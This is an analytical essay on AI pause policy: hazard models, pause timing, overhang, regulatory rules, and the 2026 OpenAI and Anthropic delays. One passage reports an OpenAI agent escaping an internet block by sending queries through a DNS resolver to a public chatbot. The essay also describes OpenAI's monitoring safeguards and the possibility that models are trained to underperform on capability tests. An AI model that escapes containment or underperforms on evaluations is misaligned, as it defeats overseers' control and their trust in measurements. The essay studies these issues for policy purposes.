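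*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Michael Dickens, 2026) gives further reasons to expect that delay would make a pause harder. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people would be so valuable that companies would lobby harder against stopping. It could also help people break the rules, because inspectors will find it much harder to catch research that needs only one person in a garage with a good AI model instead of a team of experts. Dickens expects AI to speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. Anthropic's experiment gives this some support, since its AI researchers did best where they had a score to improve.

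Even without AI's help, research would become easier to hide as it required less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model needs 10,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need about 370 after three years (10,000 ÷ 3³), assuming the same training time and no improvement in the chips.

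Developers who plan to stop at the last minute would also have to judge the risk under great pressure. Dickens points out that stopping would certainly lose them profits, while continuing would bring only a chance of disaster. They might also expect a competitor to build the dangerous system anyway. They could easily persuade themselves that the next model was safe enough.

Some of this could work the other way. Dickens accepts that the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it far more if it took people's jobs, which might make a pause politically easier. Commenters on Grace's essay pointed out that the US government had recently acted quickly to restrict Anthropic's Fable model, but another commenter thought that restricting a model's release was worse than useless if its developer could keep improving it. Comparing polls taken as AI replaces more workers with the industry's lobbying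 spending over the same period would give some idea of whether public anger or industry money had more political influence.

Grace also expects an early pause to make later ones easier, because officials would already have the systems in place and people who thought technology was unstoppable would have seen somebody stop it. Critics compared this with the Covid lockdowns, which gave governments practice but also made many people unwilling to accept such measures again. A pause on frontier research would disrupt daily life much less than a lockdown, but if no danger appeared during the pause, its opponents could say it had been pointless. One commenter gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. A short trial would provide better evidence than the Covid comparison, because researchers could measure support for further action before and after it.

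### How the two sides could settle it

A later pause might be more useful but less likely to happen. Suppose that a year of pausing with near-human AI would produce as much useful safety research as three years with today's models. If waiting cut the chance of getting any pause from 30% to 10%, a year's pause now and a year's pause later would produce the same amount of useful research on average. The argument for waiting therefore needs evidence that AI greatly speeds up the difficult parts of safety research and that governments will still be able to stop AI development later.

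The speed of the takeoff period matters for the second of these. Governments may have years to notice and respond if AI research speeds up gradually, but they may miss the right moment if it speeds up abruptly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would probably accelerate a lot afterwards. Developers could test this by publishing how much each new model speeds up their research.

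In August, the AI Futures Project itself warned that waiting had risks, because a government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI had fully automated software engineering until it had passed more dangerous milestones. It also thought early practice would help officials manage a later slowdown competently. At the time, its members disagreed about whether to slow down aggressively straight away. By 1 December, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's view was that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to allow time for negotiations with China.

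This change brings the group close to Grace and Dickens in practice, because anyone who expects takeoff to begin in 2027 has little time left to wait. Dickens notes that even a pause sought "as soon as possible" may not start until AI has reached human level, since politicians must first agree on it. For people with forecasts like Erdil's, the choice between an early and a late pause is still open.

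### How long would be enough?

Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two fit the view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can make the risks from AI very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would require many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

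Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for an even longer halt, possibly lasting decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might still be too short. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would rather plan for a long halt and let governments shorten it than plan for a short one and run out of time. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions could include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, which would take that long to build even if researchers found the right method in the first month.

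Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for more capable systems, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Such a pause can't end too early if the tests of readiness are reliable, but companies and governments would have no end date to plan around.

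The length of delay people propose also depends on how they weigh the harms of waiting. In most of Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is a few years or less, even when the initial risk is fairly high. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of old age or disease during a long delay when superintelligence might have saved them. Someone who also cared about future generations could accept the same risk estimates and want to wait much longer.

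The slowdowns companies are discussing would gain much less time than any of these proposals aim for. Lifland estimates that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Häggström reached a much higher upper limit, twelve to eighteen months, by assuming no progress during the waits. Delaying the first stage of one model's training by six weeks, while other research continued, would gain only two or three days.

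These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. But at its initial length, the wait would provide less than half of even the one extra year Amodei hopes for. The AI Futures Project thinks stricter American rules could provide about a year before China caught up, and an international agreement could provide years or even decades. The United States might be able to gain enough time on its own if Amodei is right about how hard alignment is, but it would need China's cooperation if Lifland or the MIRI researchers are right.

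## When does delay lower the chance of catastrophe?

Delay lowers the chance of catastrophe when people learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the danger of living longer with the AI they already have. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this trade-off mathematically for one company that divides its compute among serving customers, making its models more capable, and researching safety. Rivals affect the model only by limiting how long the company can delay. A catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

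### How danger adds up

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. For example:

- A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12.
- The probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

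The AI Futures Project gives an example of a full-speed takeoff period with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to H = 1.386. Halving H would lower that chance to 50%, rather than halving it to 37.5%. A hazard can also be greater than 1, and at 3 per month, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within about a week.

Gan distinguishes two sources of danger, following Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up the longer the model is in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

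Suppose today's model has a state hazard of 0.002 a month, and moving to the next one carries a step hazard of 0.1. If the move takes six months, H is 0.112 and the chance of catastrophe is 10.6%. If it takes twelve months and nobody learns anything, H rises to 0.124 and the chance to 11.7%. But if research in the extra six months halves the step hazard, H falls to 0.074 and the chance to 7.1%.

### The equations

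The clock starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. Capability, F, runs from 0 at that point to 1 when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speeds up when it gets more compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. φ(F) measures how much AI speeds up research. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

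Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = a × σ(F) × y(s)

σ(F) is what a normal month of safety research is expected to teach at each level of capability, and *a* corrects that figure if research turns out more or less productive. The multiplier y(s) depends on s, the share of compute that goes to safety research. It equals 1 at the usual share of 5%, but only 2.74 if the company puts all its compute into safety, because returns diminish.

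The hazard, λ, is then

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the monthly state hazard of a model of capability F. k(F) is the step hazard of each unit of progress, so multiplying it by the speed of progress gives the step hazard per month. The last factor is the protection that knowledge provides. Every extra 0.69 of S halves both kinds of hazard, and knowledge gained from an early model protects people from later ones just as well.

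At full speed, the company spends half its compute on capability, 5% on safety and the rest on customers. Progress is slow for a year and then accelerates. Half the capability gain and three quarters of the danger occur in the last three of the 18 months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end.

The model also needs a figure for how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Gan derives one from the AI Futures Project's guess that a cap on risk could cut the 75% chance of catastrophe to about 40%. He treats the cap as a one-year pause at the start, with compute held constant. To produce the 40%, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve such months cut H from 1.386 to 0.493, and waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance. The model therefore shows what follows if safety research works about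 as well as the forecasters guessed, and is not evidence that it works.

### What a limit on risk demands

A government might want to promise both that AI will never be too dangerous and that the country's companies won't fall too far behind. Gan expresses the first promise as a ceiling of 0.0492 on the monthly hazard from three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The second is a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The calculation runs as follows:

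1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. To bring it down to the ceiling, the company needs safety knowledge of ln(57), or about 4.05. That is 5.8 halvings of the hazard.
3. With all its compute in safety research, the company gains about 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus 12. If research is only a fraction *a* as productive as assumed, the company needs 17.2/*a* months, which is more than 30 whenever *a* is below 0.57.

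If research productivity is below 0.57 of the assumed level, changing the date of a pause or the order of the research makes no difference, because the company can't learn enough in the 30 months available. At half the assumed productivity, for example, it would need 34 months. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation assumes the company uses all its compute for safety during those 30 months, which leaves none for building the more capable models.

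Gan therefore looks for a schedule that a company could follow. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and makes no progress on capability. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development at the original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The remaining seven eighths go to safety research.

Both promises hold under this schedule if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% at the assumed productivity. Nobody knows whether any schedule would work if research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

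Customers get nothing from the company for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value of its services over five years, because growing compute puts most of that value in the later years. A company that went without customers for that long would need another source of money, which the model doesn't include.

If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, a less restrictive schedule would be enough. The company would study safety for 7.5 months and then give 21% of its compute to capability, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This would reduce services over five years by 4.1% and leave an 8% chance of catastrophe. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the government keep a limit on risk with a much smaller loss of services.

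A ceiling on monthly hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A company that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would accumulate an H of 1.476, or a 77% chance of catastrophe. The schedules above have a much lower total risk because their hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

### Which months are worth most?

One more month of pause lowers H by mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard incurred during the month of pause. At the start of the takeoff period, the reduction is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117. It shrinks as the current model gets more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead. By month 15.9 it is negative, so a pause that starts later raises H. This formula leaves out the growth of compute during the pause.

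In Gan's model, pausing for a year at the start and giving the freed research compute to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project and Bostrom, who expect time to be most useful late in development, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan tests their idea by assuming that safety research triples in productivity over the takeoff period. Pausing at the start still works best, because early knowledge protects people at every later stage.

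Waiting to start a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if early knowledge also goes out of date. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end and research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause starts immediately. Even in this case, which favours waiting the most, the gain is three percentage points, and a government that waited nine months might no longer be able to arrange a pause.

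The model covers only the period after AI can fully automate software engineering, so these results don't show that a pause should begin today.

### Four rules for slowing down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four rules for the US government. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards those that work better but are harder to run, using either compute shares or older models but not both. Gan simulated all four under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and later danger, adjusting each rule to delay AI by at most a year. The last column gives the fall in the chance of catastrophe in percentage points, with the range across the ten sets in brackets. A minus sign means the chance rises.

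| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause, with all compute serving customers | How long training stops | What anyone learns meanwhile | 12 (6 to 17) |
| Compute shares, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety | How much compute capability research gets | How fast capability still grows, and how useful the safety work is | 59 (15 to 71) |
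| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models do the research | The length of the delay, which depends on how much AI speeds up research | 7 (−12 to 36) |
| A cap on risk, such as 1% a month for each company | The risk that assessors estimate | How long development takes, and whether the estimates are right | 10 (−24 to 74) |

The pause does little to lower the risk in these simulations because none of the freed research compute goes to safety research. When Gan moved that compute to safety, a year's pause lowered the risk by 55 points. The AI Futures Project would like a pause to include some safety research, but left it out of the simplest version because allowing it would complicate enforcement.

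Compute shares do best because they devote a lot of compute to safety from the first month. But a company could get around them by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It would also have the government measure capability and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on those measurements, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this.

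A rule that only older models may help with AI research would give society more warning, because the public would get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it for that work. Auditors enforcing the rule would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. In the simulations, the rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the models in use are already dangerous, so it raises the risk if safety research is weak.

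The AI Futures Project considers a well-run cap on risk the best of the four. Outside assessors would work inside each company with an employee's access, and the government would average their risk estimates. A company could stay under the cap by using a safer design that needed ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. The other rules give it no reason to do either. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use biased estimates to punish a company it disliked. The example cap is also very loose. American regulators allow aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, while this cap would allow each company a one-in-a-hundred chance of a far worse catastrophe every month.

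In Gan's simulation, the cap performs poorly because the company does not slow down or move compute to safety until its hazard reaches the ceiling, around month 13. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the company has to slow down so much that a low monthly hazard adds up over several years, and the total risk rises. The schedule that puts learning first keeps the same ceiling and leaves far less risk. The weakness comes from waiting until the last moment, and a cap could avoid it by requiring companies to show in advance how they will make their later models safe.

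### Would stored-up compute make the end of a pause dangerous?

Overhang is unused capacity, mainly compute, that builds up during a pause and allows fast progress afterwards. Jeffrey Heninger explains the worry in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023). Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capability for five years while chips keep improving, then lift the ban completely. If compute doubled every six months, companies would restart with about a thousand times as much as before (2¹⁰). Capability might then jump, leaving researchers and the public less time to adjust to each new level than if nobody had paused.

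The AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Bostrom also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good, partly because of overhang.

Gan examines a 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything. If compute stands still, the company carries on afterwards as before, so the pause only adds a year of state hazard. If compute keeps growing, the company progresses faster after the pause and spends fewer months at each of the later, more dangerous levels. For a pause at the start, waiting adds 0.028 to H, but the faster progress afterwards reduces it by 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

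A later pause reduces the risk afterwards by about as much as an earlier one, but it adds more risk while it lasts because the company is holding a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8. A pause that starts at month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by almost eight percentage points.

In this model, the rush that critics fear makes an early pause safer. That result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger AI system is equally dangerous whether the company takes it quickly or slowly.

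### Is fast progress more dangerous?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. In their model, the monthly hazard from new technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If progress becomes twice as fast, the monthly hazard is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so the total hazard is 2^(ζ−1) times as high. If ζ is 1, as in Gan's model, speed makes no difference to the total. Doubling the speed doubles the total if ζ is 2 and cuts it by about 30% if ζ is 0.5.

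This can reverse the result for a pause in which nobody learns anything. With Gan's other numbers and a ζ of 2 for step hazard, the year-long pause at the start would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. The pause stops helping once ζ is above roughly 1.6. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but it could well be above 1, because staff who have half as long to test each model will probably miss more problems.

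In this example, the benefit of learning easily outweighs the three percentage points of risk that overhang adds, because the model assumes that a year of safety research at the usual rate removes nearly two thirds of later hazard. A company also doesn't have to rush when a pause ends. In the learning-first schedule, it restarts at its old pace and uses the extra compute for safety. Overhang is dangerous when a pause ends with no rules in place, as might happen if an agreement collapsed.

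Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more broadly that faster technological progress often makes humanity safer in the long run. If today's world carries any state hazard, staying in it forever makes a catastrophe certain. Going back to the technology of 1924 would remove many present dangers, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety. The revised version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

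2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, took this to mean that slowing down usually makes a dangerous situation worse. But the post also quotes a passage from the revised paper saying that faster growth adds to the danger of new technology when ζ is effectively above 1. The argument also concerns speeding up all technology together, while an AI slowdown would hold back capability and let safety research continue.

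Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which slower technological growth makes survival possible. The yearly hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is years from now and the divisor represents safety measures that improve with time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard over the whole future adds up to 2, and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. People who want to slow AI believe that the world is in this second position, with capability outpacing safety measures that need time.

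### Has overhang happened before?

Heninger looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a record in 1947, did not really resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and when drivers put them into cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

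AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and the biologists who ended their moratorium in 1975 kept strict guidelines. Investors and talented people move to other fields during a ban, and the money might return quickly afterwards, but the people would take longer. Chipmakers would have less reason to improve AI chips if their customers stopped training new models. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* likewise argues that a pause reduces demand for chips, better algorithms and data centres, so companies would not catch up quickly or fully after it ended.

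The cases Heninger studied are good evidence against assuming that a rush will follow any pause, but they apply less well to the pauses people now propose. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies would still earn money from customers and have a reason to buy more chips, and their researchers could expect to resume training within months. A long ban that emptied the data centres would be more like Heninger's cases.

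### Compute or better algorithms?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether, after a pause, companies would catch up with the level they would have reached anyway or resume at the old rate from where they stopped. How far they catch up depends on whether AI improves mainly through more compute or through better algorithms, which use compute more efficiently. One way to tell is to ask how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing missing. If it would have been much worse, researchers still had a lot to discover, and a pause in research would have delayed those discoveries.

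If compute kept growing during a one-year pause but algorithms did not improve at all, companies could make up a little over half of the lost year. Nobody has tested this, and it is a rough figure based on two estimates. Gan cites a study by Sevilla and colleagues that found the compute used to train AI models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or quadrupled every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms add a further threefold gain each year. Together, these gains are equivalent to twelve times as much compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, chips and spending account for about 56% of that growth and algorithms for 44%.

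Compute and algorithms are probably less separate than this split suggests. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, so a company that restarts with four times as much compute can also find them faster. And a ban on training would not stop people from thinking of more efficient methods.

In Gan's model, a company that pauses for 12 months at the start reaches the end of the takeoff period only 5.2 months late. That result depends on ε, the response of research to compute, which is an assumption. Other values in the same formula give different delays:

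| If research gets four times the compute, it goes | Value of ε | Final delay after a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast | 0.25 | 7.6 months |
| Twice as fast | 0.5 | 5.2 months |
| Four times as fast | 1 | 2.8 months |

If good ideas are the main limit on research, a pause gains most of the time it appears to gain and leaves a smaller overhang. If compute is the main limit, most of that time is lost soon after the pause ends, unless the company restarts slowly. Growing compute would also help a rival catch up. In Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time a rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after both sides have paused for two years.

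### Which conclusions survive different guesses?

The main inputs to these calculations are judgements. The AI Futures Project chose 18 months, 75% and 40% as example values. Gan made assumptions about how research responds to compute and how much AI speeds it up, and also assumed that the danger at full speed is half state hazard and half step hazard. The table shows how changing some of these inputs affects how productive safety research must be, relative to the original assumption, for a company to keep both promises.

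| Changed assumption | Minimum for any schedule | Enough for a year of learning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed risk of 25%, 10% or 5% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed takeoff period of 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early knowledge goes out of date | 0.49 | 1.07 |

People who think 75% is far too high can still use the result, because the required productivity stays the same when the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. If the government instead kept the original ceiling, it would be much easier to meet at those risk levels.

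The loss to customers is less stable. With a 36-month takeoff period, they would lose 43% of five-year services instead of 13% if a year of learning came first, because they would get nothing for four of the five years.

Losing early knowledge harms the schedule most. If half of that knowledge goes out of date, the strategy of learning first fails even when research is as productive as assumed.

If safety research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the share of compute for capability research raises the total risk, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. This holds whatever the numbers, as long as models are dangerous to operate at all. In the original scenario, the limit would then add 5.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and using older models for research would add 16.8.

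Guesses about how much safety research achieves vary widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a 50% risk and estimates that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point. In terms of hazard, that is about one thirty-fifth of the rate Gan assumes. At that rate, the ceiling would require about fifty years of all-out safety research instead of 17.2 months. The estimate may be much too low, however, because it was made before researchers had today's models to study.

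## Can one company or one country slow down alone?

Two American companies slowed part of their own work in 2026, although no law required it and no rival had promised to do the same. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, for two weeks in the summer and for eleven days in September. Anthropic put off training one model by at least six weeks. Nobody has run a larger trial of slowing down, but these delays were very short compared with the year or more that most arguments for it depend on.

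### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI considers this stage especially risky because a capable model may have access to tools, sensitive systems and networks during training.

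OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks under its own safety rules. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs.

The company spent much of the time on security. It separated risky programs more strictly from the internet and from each other, and extended its automated monitoring to more runs. Detectors now check a model's internal activity each time it produces a word fragment, and send anything suspicious for a more thorough automated investigation. If that investigation finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

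OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers. A company that monitored everything it ran would have about 17% less compute for that work, or two months' worth over a year. The safeguards could therefore slow research more than the two-week pause did.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's safeguards failed to keep an agent off the internet during a test of information search on 20 September. The agent could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it closed the gap and looked for others. During this second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers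 should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and barred internet access during it, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, staff use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring now stops a training job automatically if a model reaches the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

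No rival joined OpenAI in the first pause. A few days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had published a report arguing that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and that neither was stopping altogether. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the pause helped OpenAI by keeping more of its researchers from leaving.

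The two-week pause didn't obviously hurt OpenAI's business either. The company had launched Astra by 11 September, and Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. So a leading company can stop for two weeks and keep its place. It might not be able to do the same for six months, since customers and investors would have much longer to leave.

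The first pause gave OpenAI two weeks to fix weaknesses it knew about, but the agent that escaped in September found one the company had missed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than fix the length of a delay in advance. By that test the first pause was too short, although OpenAI might have missed the same weakness during a longer one if nobody had thought to look there.

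### Anthropic's delay

Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and that it would wait longer if necessary.

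Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be a substantial share of Anthropic's lead, but the rest of the company's research continued, so Lifland estimates that the delay slows the field by only two or three days. A company can give up a good part of its lead in releasing a particular model and still hardly slow the field.

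Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes wait before anything has gone wrong. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the delay has made the next model safer, and Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the delay to be sure.

### What if the careful developer falls behind?

The usual objection to slowing down alone is that it gives the lead to whoever cares least about safety. A company that stops also loses the revenue that pays for the compute and staff it needs to study dangerous models. Amodei makes the same argument about countries, and one of his reasons not to pause is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first.

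Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. A careful company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches superintelligence first, and its careless rival has a 40% chance. At full speed the careful company has a 70% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%, or 26%. If a pause cuts its chance of winning to 50% and its AI gets no safer, the overall risk rises to 30%. To break even, the company must use the pause to lower its own risk from 20% to 12%. If it gets its risk below 12%, the pause reduces the overall risk even though the careless rival wins more often.

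People who reject one-sided restraint therefore need to believe that the careful developer would learn little from a pause or fall far behind during it. The calculation also depends on that developer actually being more careful than its rival. If both companies posed the same risk, it wouldn't matter which won, and any safety gained during the pause would be a benefit.

Amodei's alternative is a strategy he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic stays near the front and shows that responsible practices are possible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and finds that rivals then become more interested in those practices. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad trade-off, because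 racing towards superintelligence encourages others to race too, and Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei says the approach also works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all its influence.

### How long would a rival need to catch up?

If a leader stops, a rival six months behind may take longer than six months to catch up if it has been learning from the leader, because its progress will slow once there is less to learn. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they train models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation.

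In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns this into a model in which the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. A simplified version, with constant research speeds, works as follows:

1. The leader advances one unit a month. The follower is six units behind and keeps pace, gaining 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. It is therefore copying 13.3% of the gap each month.
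2. The leader halts. At first the follower still gains about one unit a month, but it has less to copy as the gap narrows.
3. After six months the follower is still 1.9 units behind and is moving at less than half its old speed.
4. It draws level after about 12 months.

The catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that the follower copies each month and u is the ratio of the follower's copied progress to its own progress when the leader halts. In the example u is 4, so the time is ln(5)/0.133, or 12.1 months. The same formula gives the catch-up times below for other leads and amounts of copying.

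| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Four-month lead | Six-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 8.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 8.0 months | 12.1 months | 16.1 months |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 15.4 months | 20.5 months |

Gan's full model, in which AI speeds up research on both sides, gives a share of 81% at the start. Gan worked backwards to that figure from a six-month lead and the AI Futures Project's guess of a 12-month catch-up time, so the 81% isn't independent evidence for the 12 months. Researchers could test both numbers by watching how quickly Chinese companies progress when American ones make distillation harder or keep their best models private for longer.

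A company that pauses alone has much less time before its American rivals catch up. They have similar amounts of compute and do far more of their own research, which puts them nearer the top of the table, and they may start only two or three months behind. The company could probably keep its lead through a delay of several weeks, like those OpenAI and Anthropic have made, but not through a delay of a year.

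A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In Gan's model, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both are at the same level. Because research responds weakly to extra compute, the leader could match that speed with only 0.86% of its compute. The AI Futures Project proposes leaving 5% for making models more capable, which is well above this threshold. If the leader used 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

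Even if the leader stays ahead, any slowdown that shrinks its lead leaves it less time for a complete pause later, when it might need that time more.

### The risk to the world when one country pauses

A one-sided pause can make the leader's AI safer but still leave the world exposed to danger from the follower's. Gan therefore adds up the danger from both countries, assuming that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. The leader can pause alone for at most 12 months at the start of the takeoff period without losing its lead. If it pauses for all 12 while the follower keeps racing, the chance falls to 29%.

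Persuading the follower to pause for the same 12 months would lower the risk only to 27%. This is partly because, in the model, a follower creates no danger until its AI can fully automate software engineering, and the follower reaches that point just as the leader's pause ends. The leader then restarts with a year of extra safety knowledge and more compute. A mutual pause has a greater advantage when it lasts longer than 12 months, because the leader can't pause that long alone.

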